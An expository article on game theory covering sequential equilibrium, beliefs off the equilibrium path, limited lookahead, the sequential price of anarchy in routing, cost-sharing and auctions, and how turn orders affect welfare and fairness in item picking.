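### Hidden moves and empty threats

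Backward induction needs some changes when players cannot see every earlier move. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Subgame-Perfect Nash Equilibrium* describes the general procedure. The analyst starts with a subgame (a part of the tree that forms a game of its own) that contains no smaller subgame, instead of starting with a last decision. They find a Nash equilibrium of that subgame, replace the subgame with the resulting payoffs, and continue towards the start of the game. If a subgame has several Nash equilibria, each one leads to a different prediction for the whole game.

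A subgame must start at a single decision point and cannot split an information set. When moves are hidden, there may be very few subgames, and then subgame perfection rules out very little.

The entry game shows how easily this can happen. In the basic game, subgame perfection rules out the incumbent's empty threat to fight. Now suppose that the entrant can open either a small store or a large one, with the same payoffs, and that the incumbent must respond before it can tell which. The incumbent knows that someone has entered and would still rather accommodate, but its decision now covers two points in the tree, so no subgame starts there. The only subgame is the whole game, so every Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect, including the one in which the entrant stays out for fear of a fight. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, writes about a similar entry game that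 the implausible equilibrium "escapes elimination by a technicality".

This incumbent can still decide against a price war once the entrant arrives, unlike one that has to budget for the war in advance. The threat survives only because of how the definition works.

### What players believe

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, solved this problem by adding beliefs to the definition of equilibrium. A belief gives the probability that a player assigns to being at each point in an information set. An equilibrium then consists of strategies and beliefs that together meet two conditions.

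One requirement is sequential rationality, which means that at every information set, including those never reached, a player's strategy must be the best for the rest of the game, given their beliefs and the other players' strategies. This rules out the incumbent's threat to fight in the game with two store sizes. Whatever the incumbent believes about the store's size, it gets 2 from accommodating and 0 from fighting, so it will accommodate and the entrant will enter.

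The other condition, consistency, requires the beliefs to fit the strategies. If play reaches an information set with positive probability, the beliefs there must follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities. For example, if the entrant opens a large store with probability 0.9 and a small one with probability 0.1, an incumbent that sees a new store must believe with probability 0.9 that it is large. But if the entrant always stays out, Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero. Kreps and Wilson therefore imagine that players make every possible mistake with some small probability. The beliefs must be the limit of what Bayes' rule gives as these probabilities shrink to zero. A sequential equilibrium is a set of strategies and beliefs that meets both conditions.

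MIT OpenCourseWare's *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information* gives an example with three players. The first can end the game or pass the move to the second, who chooses between T and B. The third then moves without seeing that choice. Suppose the first player's strategy is to end the game and the second's is to choose T. The third player then gets to move only if the first made a mistake, and B was chosen only if the second made one too. If the second player makes that mistake with probability ε, the third should assign probability 1 − ε to T. This approaches 1 as mistakes become rare, so a belief that B is more likely would be inconsistent.

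Kreps and Ramey (1987) showed in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* that sometimes no single alternative set of strategies can explain the beliefs at an unreached information set, contrary to another of Kreps and Wilson's claims.

### Doubts about what others want

The same tools can handle uncertainty about other players' payoffs. Suppose the entrant does not know whether the incumbent would like a price war. With probability t the incumbent is tough: it has other stores to protect, and fighting is worth 3 to it. Otherwise fighting is worth 0, as before. In the tree, chance moves first and chooses the kind of incumbent, which only the incumbent sees. The entrant's information set therefore has two points, and the entrant assigns probability t to the one where the incumbent is tough.

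A tough incumbent fights and any other accommodates, so t is also the chance of a fight. Entry is worth 2 − 3t to the entrant, so it is worthwhile only if t is below 2/3, the same threshold as before. At t = 0.5, entry is worth 0.5 and the entrant comes in. At t = 0.7, it is worth −0.1 and the entrant stays out, although three incumbents in ten would have accommodated. Those three benefit because entrants cannot tell them from the tough ones. If a regulator published enough about the incumbents' finances to tell them apart, entrants would come into only those three towns. At t = 2/3 the entrant is indifferent, so an analyst whose estimate of t is close to that value should not be confident about either prediction.

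In longer games, even a small doubt can change the prediction. In another example from MIT OpenCourseWare, player 1 can stop the game at once, which gives both players 4, or continue. Player 2 can then stop, which gives player 1 a payoff of 5 and player 2 a payoff of 2, or continue. If both continue, player 1 moves again. Stopping then gives each player 3, while continuing gives player 1 a payoff of 1 and player 2 a payoff of −5. By backward induction, player 1 would stop at the last move, so player 2 would continue. Player 1 therefore stops at once.

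Now suppose player 2 thinks there is a 10% chance that player 1 is an unusual type who always continues. If an ordinary player 1 always stopped at once, player 2 would take continuing as proof that player 1 is the unusual type, and would stop to avoid losing 5. But then an ordinary player 1 could get 5 instead of 4 by continuing. If an ordinary player 1 always continued, player 2 would learn nothing from seeing player 1 continue. Player 2 would then continue too, since continuing is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 5 = 2.2 on average and stopping is worth 2. An ordinary player 1 would then get 3, which is less than the 4 from stopping at once.

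So in equilibrium both players have to randomize. Player 2 continues with probability 1/2, which makes continuing worth 4 to player 1, the same as stopping. An ordinary player 1 continues with probability 7/9. After seeing player 1 continue, player 2 believes that player 1 is ordinary with probability 7/8, which makes player 2 also indifferent between stopping and continuing. Counting both types of player 1, the game goes past the first move 80% of the time, compared with never when there is no doubt about player 1's type.

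### Beliefs about things that do not happen

Sequential equilibrium still allows some odd predictions, because consistency does not limit how likely one mistake is compared with another. In an example by Rasmusen, an entrant is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the incumbent does not know which. Accommodating is worth 50 to the incumbent, fighting a strong entrant 0, and fighting a weak one 60. In one equilibrium, both kinds of entrant come in and the incumbent accommodates, because fighting would be worth only 30 on average. In another, both stay out because the incumbent would fight, believing that any entrant is weak with probability 0.9, which makes fighting worth 54.

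Nobody enters in this second equilibrium, so nothing contradicts the incumbent's belief. Rasmusen considers the equilibrium implausible because there is no reason for weak entrants to enter by mistake nine times as often as strong ones, but consistency allows it. The threat holds whenever the incumbent believes the chance of a strong entrant is below 1/6.

One further restriction on beliefs is Cho and Kreps's intuitive criterion, under which a player who sees an unexpected move must rule out anyone who could not have gained from it, however others respond. Rasmusen illustrates this with a university that admits students to an economics doctorate. Ninety per cent of potential applicants hate economics, and the rest love it. Admitting someone who hates it gives both sides −10, and admitting someone who loves it gives both sides 20. A rejected applicant gets −1. There is an equilibrium in which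 nobody applies, because the university would assume that any applicant had a 90% chance of hating economics and reject them. But people who hate economics lose by applying whether or not they get in, so under the intuitive criterion the university must conclude that an applicant loves economics. It should then admit them, which rules out this equilibrium.

The criterion doesn't help with the entry example, since both weak and strong entrants would gain by entering if the incumbent accommodated. Rasmusen suggests trying the most extreme beliefs first. If the incumbent would respond the same way when certain that the entrant was strong as when certain that it was weak, its belief doesn't matter. If the responses differ, the prediction depends on how players would interpret a move that never happens in the predicted equilibrium, so past data from that equilibrium cannot settle how they would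 interpret it.

Game theorists have traditionally found these equilibria by guessing plausible strategies and checking them, and Rasmusen wrote in 2005 that algorithms were of no use. In *Symbolic Computation of Sequential Equilibria*, Graf, Engesser and Nebel have since shown how to write sequential rationality and consistency as a finite system of polynomial equations and inequalities. A computer can then find the sequential equilibria exactly, at least in small games.

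### Games too large to solve

When a game tree is too big to solve backwards, the analyst should first check whether the game has some special structure. In a draft, players who value all items identically have no reason to pick strategically, so disagreements make the game hard to solve. Kalinowski and colleagues give a method for any number of players that is fast if the players disagree about the value of only a few items. With k disputed items and m others, the number of steps grows as k! × m^(k+1). That is about 250,000 steps for 2 disputed items and 50 others, but far too many to compute for 10 disputed items.

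It may also be possible to cut branches without changing the answer, and Goldberg and colleagues use two rules to do this. First, players on their last turn take whatever adds most to the value of what they have. Second, if the player to move and some other player each value one item above all the other remaining items together, the player to move takes it at once. In the three-player game above, these rules determine every move after A opens with u. B values v at 32 and the other four items at 15 in total, while A values v at 16 and the other four at 15, so B takes v. C then takes x for the same reason, and only last turns remain, which the first rule decides.

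If neither approach works, the analyst can look only a few moves ahead. Claude Shannon proposed this for chess in the 1950s. His method expands the tree to a fixed depth, estimates the value of each position there, and uses backward induction from those estimates. Groenland and Schäfer turned the idea into a model of how players behave. In a k-lookahead outcome, each player considers their own move and the next k − 1 moves, and acts as if the game ended there. With k = 1, players take what is best at the moment, and with k equal to the total number of moves, they look ahead to the end of the game. For a draft with 20 items, looking three moves ahead from the start means checking 6,840 sequences instead of 2.4 × 10¹⁸.

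Besides saving computation, limited lookahead may be more realistic, because players often know who will move next and what that player wants, but not who will move after that. However, the prediction can depend on how far ahead the players look. In the A, B, A example, if A looks two moves ahead, A compares holding x, worth 3, with holding y, worth 2, and takes x. A has to look three moves ahead to find the better opening move, because the two-move estimate leaves out the item A will get on the last move. An analyst who doesn't know how far ahead the players look can solve the game for several values of k and check whether the predictions agree.

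Looking further ahead does not always improve results. In the example with the bike, travellers who look only at their own move never choose the long walk. Groenland and Schäfer also studied a simple class of traffic networks in which all travellers have the same routes and no ties occur. There, the possible outcomes are exactly the Nash equilibria for every k, so more foresight does not reduce the worst-case loss. It can still benefit individuals, since only full lookahead guarantees the first traveller the shortest journey. In some games where players share the cost of what they use, however, total costs fall or stay the same as players look further ahead.

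A designer who cannot predict play under the current rules may be able to switch to rules that are easier to analyse. For example, players can submit complete rankings in advance, as students at Harvard Business School do for courses, and a clerk then picks for them. *Equilibria in Sequential Allocation* (Aziz, Goldberg and Walsh, 2017) gives a fast way to compute a Nash equilibrium of this game for any number of players. The analyst simulates honest picking and notes the order in which the items are taken. If every player submits that order as their ranking, they all get what honest picking would have given them, and none of them can gain by submitting a different ranking.

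However, players may not find this equilibrium on their own. Aziz and colleagues show that even two players who keep revising their rankings in response to each other can cycle through the same rankings without settling. It is also not the only equilibrium. In the A, B, A example, both players submit x, y, z in this equilibrium and get 4 and 3. If both instead submit y, z, x, the order from the reverse method, they get 5 and 2, and again neither can gain by changing their ranking.

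## Measuring what selfish play costs

To judge whether the behaviour they predict is a problem, researchers compare its outcome with the best possible one. In the A, B, A picking game, the players get items worth 7 to them in total, while the best division is worth 8. To compare losses across games of different sizes, researchers divide the best possible welfare by the predicted welfare, which here gives 8/7, or about 1.14.

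### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy is this ratio for the worst Nash equilibrium. If players have costs instead of payoffs, researchers divide the equilibrium cost by the lowest possible cost, so that 1 still means no loss. Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou introduced the measure in 1999. Its value for a class of games, such as all road networks, is the value for the worst game in the class.

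The sequential price of anarchy is the same ratio, calculated for the worst subgame perfect equilibrium when players move in turn. It is also calculated for the worst order of moves, unless the designer has fixed the order. In the three-player draft with two equilibrium outcomes, the best division is worth 121 and the equilibria are worth 107 and 97. The ratio for that picking order is therefore 121/97, or about 1.25, although the players might well reach the better equilibrium.

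Taking turns can eliminate the loss from selfish play. Suppose two users each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. The fast one gives 6 to a lone user, or 3 each if both users choose it. The slow one gives 4 to a lone user, or 2 each if both choose it.

| | Other user picks fast | Other user picks slow |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from picking fast | 3 | 6 |
| Payoff from picking slow | 4 | 2 |

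The best total is 10, with one user at each provider. Both ways of splitting up are Nash equilibria, but users who choose at the same moment may be unable to coordinate on who gets the fast provider. In a third equilibrium, each user picks the fast provider with probability 4/5. Picking fast is then worth 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 6 = 3.6 on average, and picking slow is worth 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.6, so neither user gains by switching. They choose the same provider 68% of the time, and their average total is 7.2. The price of anarchy is therefore 10/7.2, or about 1.39, whereas it would be 1 if we counted only the equilibria without random choices.

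If the users choose in turn, the second always does best by taking the provider the first did not choose. The first therefore takes the fast one and gets 6, the second gets 4, and the sequential price of anarchy is 1. Even the second user does better than the 3.6 from choosing simultaneously. Where taking turns is impractical, a designer can instead promise payments that lead the users to choose different providers.

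### Bad equilibria that turns remove

Paes Leme, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2012), in *The Curse of Simultaneity*, proposed the sequential price of anarchy because many bad equilibria seemed to require unnatural coordination. In one of their examples, machine cost sharing, each player chooses a machine and the users of a machine split its cost equally. Suppose 100 players can use either a machine that costs 1.01 or one that costs 100. If they all use the expensive machine, each pays 1. A player who switched to the cheap machine alone would pay 1.01, so nobody switches, and the group pays about 99 times as much as necessary. With n players, the price of anarchy is n.

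This equilibrium disappears when the players choose in turn. If the first 99 have picked the cheap machine, the last will too. The 99th player can count on that, and so on back to the first. Paes Leme and colleagues proved that without ties there is only one subgame perfect equilibrium, which a simple procedure finds. The procedure selects the machine that would have the lowest cost per player if everyone who can use it did, assigns those players to it, and repeats this for the remaining players. The order of moves makes no difference, and the players do not need to know it.

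Selfish players can still pay more than necessary when they choose in turn. Suppose three players can share a machine that costs 1.02, and each also has a machine of their own, costing 1, 0.5 and 0.33. The third player opts out of sharing, because even a three-way split would cost 0.34. The second then opts out rather than pay 0.51, and the first uses their own machine rather than pay 1.02. Together they pay 1.83, although sharing would have cost 1.02. In general, n players pay at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n times the lowest possible total. For 100 players, that limit is about 5.2 times the lowest total, compared with 100 times when they all choose at once.

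The improvement depends on players looking ahead. If 100 players each have their own machine costing 1 and can also share one costing 1.01 in total, players who look only at the current price will all use their own machines and pay 100 in total.

Paes Leme and colleagues found an even larger improvement in consensus games, where players choose between two options and want to match their contacts. Suppose four colleagues choose between two messaging apps. Ana and Ben exchange three messages a day, as do Cleo and Dan, and every other pair exchanges one. Each message between people on different apps gives both of them a penalty of 1. If Ana and Ben use one app and Cleo and Dan the other, each has a penalty of 2, which would rise to 3 if they switched alone. Nobody switches, so the total penalty stays at 8, although it would be 0 if all four used the same app. If they choose in turn, each can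 join those who chose earlier and trust the rest to do the same, so all end up on one app.

Taking turns does not help in every game of this type. In a cut game, players want to differ from each other. Paes Leme and colleagues give an example with four players, who could be shops choosing between two streets. Shops 3 and 4 each gain 1 from being on a different street from shop 1, and 1.1 from being on a different street from shop 2. Shops 1 and 2 gain 0.1 from avoiding each other, shops 3 and 4 do not compete, and every gain goes to both shops in the pair. The best outcome puts shops 1 and 2 on one street and 3 and 4 on the other, for a total of 8.4. But shop 1 chooses first, and shop 2 then picks the other street to gain the extra 0.1. Shops 3 and 4 gain more from avoiding shop 2, so both join shop 1, and the total falls to 4.6. If the 0.1 and the extra 0.1 in 1.1 both shrink towards zero,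 the ratio of the best total to this one approaches 2, which is also the price of anarchy when players in cut games choose at the same time.

### What ties take away

Much of the gain from taking turns vanishes when ties can leave players indifferent between choices. In *Some Anomalies of Farsighted Strategic Behavior*, Bilò, Flammini and colleagues (2015) found that if each player picks one resource and shares its cost, the sequential price of anarchy is at least (n + 1)/2. For 100 players, this is 50.5, about ten times the limit without ties. If players can pick several resources, the value for 100 players lies between 95.8 and 100. The result of Bilò and colleagues contradicts an earlier claim by Paes Leme and colleagues, who stated that their limit for machine cost sharing also holds with ties but wrote out the proof only for costs without ties.

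A consensus game with three players shows how a tie can lower the total payoff. Suppose players 1 and 2 do not interact, and each gains 1 from matching player 3, who gains 1 from each match. Player 1 moves first and picks red. If player 2 also picks red, player 3 will join them. If player 2 picks blue, player 3 is indifferent and may join player 2. In that case player 2 gets 1 with either color and may therefore pick blue, which leaves player 1 with nothing and reduces the total payoff to 2, from a possible 4. Player 1 cannot prevent this by starting with blue, since player 2 can then pick red.

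Bilò and colleagues showed that the worst ratio is exactly 3 for both consensus and cut games. For consensus games, this ratio compares payoffs from matching. A ratio of costs from failing to match would be infinite in the three-player example, because the lowest possible cost there is zero. When players in a consensus game choose at the same time, the ratio of payoffs is never more than 2, because anyone who got less than half of what their links are worth would switch. So with ties, taking turns can be worse than choosing at the same time.

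A designer can often remove ties. Paes Leme and colleagues note that a small random change to the costs is enough, so charging slightly different amounts for otherwise identical machines would restore the lower limit.

### Route choice

In road networks, taking turns can do harm even without ties. *The Inefficiency of Nash and Subgame Perfect Equilibria for Network Routing* (Correa, de Jong and colleagues, 2019) studies travellers whose time on each road rises in proportion to the number of users. In essence, its two-traveller example has a direct road to the destination that takes 4 minutes per user (4 minutes for one traveller, 8 each for two). Travellers can instead reach a junction by a fast lane, at 1 minute per user, or a slow lane, at 2. From there, a north road and a south road go to the destination. The north road starts with a narrow stretch and the south road ends with one. Each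 narrow stretch takes 1 minute per user, and the rest takes no time. A link between the roads lets a traveller drive through both narrow stretches.

| First traveller | Second traveller | First's minutes | Second's minutes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast lane, north | Slow lane, south | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Fast lane, north | Fast lane, south | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Fast lane, both narrow stretches | Direct road | 3 | 4 | 7 |

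The lowest possible total is 5 minutes. But the second traveller needs 3 minutes in either lane and may crowd into the fast one, in which case the first also needs 3. The first can therefore drive through both narrow stretches without losing any time. Every route through the junction then takes the second traveller at least 4 minutes, so the second takes the direct road, and the total is 7 minutes.

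The example has ties but does not depend on them. If the slow lane and the wide parts of the north and south roads took a few seconds longer, the detour would be the first traveller's only best choice.

Correa and colleagues proved that when two travellers with the same origin and destination take turns, the worst possible ratio is 7/5. It is 8/5 when they choose at the same time, so taking turns improves the worst case even here. But while taking turns removes some bad outcomes, it can add others. The outcome with the detour is not an equilibrium when the travellers choose at the same time, because the first could skip the detour and save a minute while the second was on the direct road. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) points out that *perfect* equilibria, a stricter form of Nash equilibrium, can only improve the worst case because they are a subset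 of the Nash equilibria.

With more players, the new outcomes become worse than the old ones. Van den Bosse, Uetz and Walter (2022), in *Exact Price of Anarchy for Weighted Congestion Games with Two Players*, collect the values for travellers who may have different origins and destinations:

| Travellers | Worst ratio, choosing at once | Worst ratio, choosing in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
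| 3 | 2.5 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.65 |
| Many | 2.5 | No limit |

The researchers who calculated the values for two and three travellers had conjectured that taking turns would always keep the ratio below 2.5. Van den Bosse and colleagues also studied pairs in which one player adds more to congestion than the other, such as a truck and a car. Taking turns improved the worst case for every such pair, but the improvement shrank as the difference between the players grew.

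### A plan with punishments

To show that the loss has no limit, Correa and colleagues designed a network in which a wasteful plan is a subgame perfect equilibrium. In the smallest version, the trip has four segments, each with many parallel streets. Each street takes a quarter of a minute per user, and links that take no time let travellers drive through several streets in the same segment. Someone who takes one empty street in each segment arrives in 1 minute.

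Under the plan, nearly all travellers move in pairs. The first of each pair drives through two unused streets in every segment, and the second takes the same route. Each passes through eight streets with two users each, which takes 8 × 2 × ¼ = 4 minutes. As the number of travellers grows, the total travel time approaches four times the lowest possible.

A traveller who takes a shorter route does not gain, because later travellers punish the deviation. In one segment after another, they join the deviator's street until it has four users. Each segment then takes the deviator at least a minute, so the trip still takes at least 4 minutes.

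Such a threat is credible because punishing takes a traveller less time than refusing to. A punisher shares a crowded street in one segment and travels alone in the other three, for a total of 1 + ¾ = 1.75 minutes. If a traveller refuses to punish, later travellers who are choosing between equally busy streets pick the refuser's. Each segment has slightly more travellers than streets, so some have to share, and the refuser ends up sharing in every segment, which takes at least 2 minutes.

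Networks with more segments and larger groups produce larger losses. With n travellers, the ratio can reach at least about √n/20, so the loss grows without bound, though slowly in this construction. The ratio can never exceed n.

Correa and colleagues concede that the plan may seem unrealistic. Everyone would have to know a complicated plan and trust thousands of strangers to carry out the punishments. The punishments also depend on ties, since later travellers must choose the refuser's streets over others that are just as good for them. The same network has another subgame perfect equilibrium with the lowest possible total, and travellers with no foresight would reach that total by taking the least busy street in each segment.

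It is an open question whether the loss can still grow without limit when there are no ties. It cannot grow without limit in the simple networks that Groenland and Schäfer studied, where outcomes without ties are Nash equilibria and the ceiling of 2.5 applies. In other networks, ties do not fully explain the loss, as the two-traveller example shows.

### Selling items one at a time

Auction houses often sell items one after another, which also makes bidders think ahead. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. In *Limits of Efficiency in Sequential Auctions*, Feldman, Lucier and Syrgkanis (2013) give an example with two identical items and two buyers. A wholesale buyer values each item at 9, and a retail buyer wants only one, which they value at 5. To win both, the wholesale buyer would have to pay 5 for each and would gain 2 × (9 − 5) = 8. If the retail buyer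 wins the first item, however, the wholesale buyer can get the second for nothing and gain 9. So the retail buyer gets the first item, and the two items are together worth 14 to their owners instead of 18.

In *Sequential Auctions and Externalities*, Paes Leme, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2011) proved that if each bidder wants only one item, the best allocation is worth at most twice as much as any subgame perfect equilibrium in which bidders do not randomize. Consider a bidder and the item they would get in the best allocation. In equilibrium, that item's price must be at least the extra value it would have given the bidder, who would otherwise have outbid the winner. Adding this up over all bidders shows that the best total is at most the equilibrium total plus all the prices paid. Since nobody pays more than their items are worth to them, the prices add up to no more than the equilibrium total.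 The worst example in the paper has a ratio of 3/2, and the upper bound with randomized bids is 4.

With diminishing returns, there is no limit to how far the outcome of selfish play can fall short of the best allocation. In another example from the same paper, two bidders each value the items in a long series at about 1 apiece. Two more items are sold after the series, and each bidder hopes to win one of them almost for free, for a gain of nearly 2. If either wins anything in the series, a third bidder will compete for the last two items and drive up their prices, so both let the whole series go to bidders who hardly value it. Those bidders have diminishing returns, so what they win early affects what they want later, which keeps the last two items cheap. With 100 items in the series, the outcome is worth about 8 and the best allocation about 108.

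When bidders with diminishing returns bid on all items at once, the ratio is at most 2. Feldman and colleagues showed that in sequential sales, the worst loss grows in proportion to the number of items or bidders, whichever is smaller, even when preferences are simpler, with some bidders wanting only one item and the rest having additive values. When all bidders have additive values, sequential first-price auctions always reach the best allocation, but the loss can be unlimited if winners pay the second-highest bid.

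### Reading a worst-case ratio

Before relying on a published ratio, a designer should check that its assumptions fit the game. The ceiling of 2.5 for route choice holds only if each road's travel time is a constant plus an amount proportional to traffic, and neither part is negative. A formula fitted to traffic data can have a negative constant and still give sensible times at every level of traffic that occurs. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) proves that the ratio has no ceiling when such formulas are allowed, even for two travellers with two routes each.

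More information about the players usually narrows the range. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) lists results for the sale of a single item, with the ratio inverted so that 100% means no loss. Every equilibrium achieves at least 63.2% of the best welfare, at least 86.5% if the bidders' values are independent of each other, and 100% if all the values come from the same distribution. A platform that knows only the first figure might therefore reject a good auction.

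The worst case may also be rare. In *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, Hill, Collins and Brown (2026) studied players who choose at the same time, with or without tolls. In any game that reaches the worst ratio, every player is indifferent between their equilibrium choice and their choice in the best outcome. In one such game, from van den Bosse and colleagues, two travellers have costs of 2 and 4 at equilibrium, a total of 6, while the lowest possible total is 3. Either traveller could switch alone to their route in the best outcome without increasing their own cost.

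The loss can still be large when players slightly prefer their equilibrium choice. Let S be the total that players would lose if each switched alone to their part in the best outcome, divided by the total cost in equilibrium. For the road networks with a ceiling of 2.5, an earlier limit that Hill and colleagues build on is (5/3)/(2/3 + S). It is 2.5 at S = 0, 2.17 at S = 0.1, and 1.43 at S = 0.5. A large loss is therefore possible only when players would lose little by switching alone, which helps a designer who wants to change their behaviour with modest incentives.

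If the players are unlikely to look far ahead, the ratio for a simpler kind of behaviour may be more relevant. *Price of Anarchy of Multi-Stage Machine Scheduling Games* (Chen and Huang, 2025) studies jobs that pass through several stages, such as welding and painting, and always join the machine with the least work. With two machines and a single stage, finishing all the jobs can take up to 1.5 times as long as necessary. This happens if two one-hour jobs take a machine each and a two-hour job then waits behind one of them, so that the last job finishes after three hours instead of two. With several stages, the worst ratio lies between 2 − 1/m and 3 − 1/m, where m is the largest number of machines at any stage. Joining the machine with the least work is not always a subgame perfect equilibrium, but players can do it without solving the game.

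A low ratio can be enough to decide whether to interfere at all. If equilibrium costs are at most 1.4 times the lowest possible, even perfect rules could cut players' current costs by no more than 29%, and a reform that costs more than that saving is not worth considering. A high ratio is much less informative, because it may come from a network or a set of bidders unlike the real ones. In that case, the designer should work out the ratio for the actual game or a simplified version of it.

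## Choosing the order of moves

When selfish play lowers the players' total value too much, changing the order of turns is often the easiest remedy to try. It needs no payments, and the players still choose for themselves. In the picking game with items x, y and z, if both players pick strategically, the items are worth a total of 7 or 8 to their owners, depending on the order of turns.

| Order | A gets | B gets | Total value |
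|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B | x, y | z | 7 |
| A, B, A | x, y | z | 7 |
| B, A, A | x, z | y | 7 |
| A, B, B | x | y, z | 8 |
| B, A, B | x | y, z | 8 |
| B, B, A | x | y, z | 8 |

The total depends only on who gets two turns. B should have them, because B values both y and z more than A does. But the designer has to know this, because if the players' values were swapped, giving B two turns would yield 7 instead of the 8 from giving them to A. A designer who doesn't know which player has which values can only look for an order that does well on average.

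### The largest total on average

Kalinowski, Narodytska and Walsh (2013) calculated such averages in *A Social Welfare Optimal Sequential Allocation Procedure*. They assume that players rank the items independently and that all rankings are equally likely. Values fall in equal steps, so with four items a player's favourite is worth 4 and the others 3, 2 and 1.

Suppose p items remain and both players pick honestly. The player to move takes their favourite, worth p, and then faces the same situation as in a new game with p − 1 items. The other player loses an item that is random from their point of view. The items left are worth slightly more to that player than the items in a new game, so their expected payoff is (p + 1)/p times the payoff from a new game.

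For the order A, B, B, A, we can work backwards from the last turn, when A gets 1. With two items left, B expects 2 and A expects 3/2 × 1 = 1.5. With three left, B expects 3 + 2 = 5 and A expects 4/3 × 1.5 = 2. At the start, A expects 4 + 2 = 6 and B expects 5/4 × 5 = 6.25.

| Order or rule | A's average | B's average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, A, B | 6.67 | 5.62 | 12.29 |
| A, B, B, A | 6 | 6.25 | 12.25 |
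| A, A, B, B | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Each item to whoever ranks it higher | 6.25 | 6.25 | 12.5 |
| A coin toss for each item | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Kalinowski and colleagues proved that strict alternation gives two honest players the largest expected total for any number of items. Alternation is also best if both play strategically, because strategic play works like honest play with the order of moves and the rankings reversed, and an alternating order still alternates when reversed.

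Its advantage over A, B, B, A is tiny, however. With four items, switching to A, B, B, A lowers expected welfare by 0.04 points and narrows the gap between the players from about 1.04 points to 0.25. The switch is usually worthwhile for anyone who cares about an even division.

The result also covers only two players, and it fails for some other patterns of value, such as when a player likes a few items equally and has no use for the rest. Real players often want the same things. In the extreme case where they agree on the value of every item, all orders give the same total, and the order affects only how that total is divided.

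When preferences are known, the order with the largest total may heavily favor one player. In one example with six items, honest alternation yields 23 points in total, while the order A, B, A, A, A, A yields 25 but gives 20 of them to A. For more than two players, nobody has proved which order is best, but with many items, every order in which each player picks once per round comes close to the best possible average.

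### Sharing out the early turns

Early turns are most valuable when players agree about what is good. *Who Picks First?* (Chernulich and Yenmez, 2026) gives the example of two fans who share tickets to eight games and rank the games in the same order, from 1 (best) to 8 (worst).

| Order | A's tickets | B's tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Alternation: A, B, A, B, A, B, A, B | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 2, 4, 6, 8 |
| Snake: A, B, B, A, A, B, B, A | 1, 4, 5, 8 | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
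| Thue–Morse: A, B, B, A, B, A, A, B | 1, 4, 6, 7 | 2, 3, 5, 8 |

Under alternation, A gets a better ticket than B in every round. The snake reverses the order each round, and the Thue–Morse order repeats the whole sequence so far with the players swapped. Under both, the ranks of each fan's tickets add up to 18. The Thue–Morse order is more even by some measures, but Chernulich and Yenmez prefer the snake because the lead switches between the fans at every step, and because fans who run the draft by hand can easily see when their next turn comes.

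Often the items do not divide evenly. A Premier League football club plays 19 home league games, so two fans who share a season ticket cannot split them equally. Chernulich and Yenmez propose that in every round, people who get fewer items pick before those who get more. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol share seven tickets, which they all rank from 1 (best) to 7, and Carol gets the extra one. They pick in the order Alice, Bob, Carol in the first round and Bob, Alice, Carol in the second, and Carol takes the last ticket. Alice gets tickets 1 and 5, Bob gets 2 and 4, and Carol gets 3, 6 and 7. Alice and Bob each prefer their own pair to any two of Carol's tickets.

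This can overcompensate them. If the tickets are worth 7 points down to 1, Alice and Bob have 10 points each and Carol has 8. When two fans share 19 games with equally spaced values, the fan with nine games gets 99 points and the fan with ten gets 91. A snake order that starts with the nine-game fan gives both 95. But players with different tastes compete less for the early picks. In simulations of three players with seven items and four players with 19, the players with an extra item still came out ahead in 60 to 78% of draws. The designer should therefore consider how similar the players' tastes are and how much the last few items are worth.

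Players may also have unequal claims, as when parties in a coalition government divide the ministries. Segal-Halevi (2019), in *Competitive Equilibrium For almost All Incomes*, gives each party a budget that reflects its claim and attaches a price to each turn. Suppose parties A, B and C have budgets of 55, 30 and 15, and there are three ministries. The parties choose in the order A, B, A, at prices of just under 40, 30 and just over 15, so C cannot afford a ministry. If the budgets are instead 45, 35 and 20, A has less than B and C combined, and the order is A, B, C. In both cases, there is a subgame perfect equilibrium in which each party gets the best set of ministries it could afford at the prices for that order.

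### What turn-taking guarantees

No order of moves can rule out envy entirely, because if two players want the same single item, the one who doesn't get it will envy the other. Researchers therefore use a weaker standard. A division is envy-free up to one good if, whenever one player envies another's set of items, removing some single item from that set would end the envy.

Honest picking meets this standard under any order in which each player picks once per round, as Amanatidis, Aziz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Revisiting the Fairness of Pure Nash Equilibria of Round-Robin*. A player values their first pick at least as much as anyone else's second pick, which was still available when they chose. They value their second pick at least as much as anyone else's third, and so on. So no player envies another once the other's first pick is set aside.

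*On picking sequences for chores* (2022) points out that honest picking is also the safest strategy for a player who fears that the others will take whatever that player likes most. But players who know what the others want may do better by picking differently, and the fairness guarantee can then fail. Goldberg and colleagues constructed a case with three players and nine items in which every equilibrium gives player C items worth 26 to C. Player A gets three items that C values at 14, 14 and 13, so C would still envy A by one or two points after the removal of any one of them.

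Goldberg and colleagues proved that a weaker guarantee still holds when values are additive and the players take turns in the same order each round. Every subgame perfect equilibrium then gives a division that is proportional up to one good. This means that each of the n players gets at least 1/n of the value they place on all the items together, or would do so with one more item from someone else's set.

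The proof uses honest picking as a fallback. The first player can secure at least 1/n of the total value by picking honestly, because in each round they value their own pick at least as much as any other player's. A later player can secure the same share of the items left at their first turn. They have missed at most n − 1 items by then, so adding the most valuable of these to their own set brings it to at least 1/n of the total. In the example, the nine items are worth 76 to C, so C's 26 is more than a third, even though C envies A. With two players, every equilibrium is also envy-free up to one good.

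Amanatidis and colleagues found a gap in the proof that asking players for complete rankings in advance guarantees envy-freeness up to one good in every equilibrium. Some of them had worked on the original result. They give a counterexample with three players and eight items, in which one player values her own items at 15 and another player's set at 16 even after any one item is removed from it.

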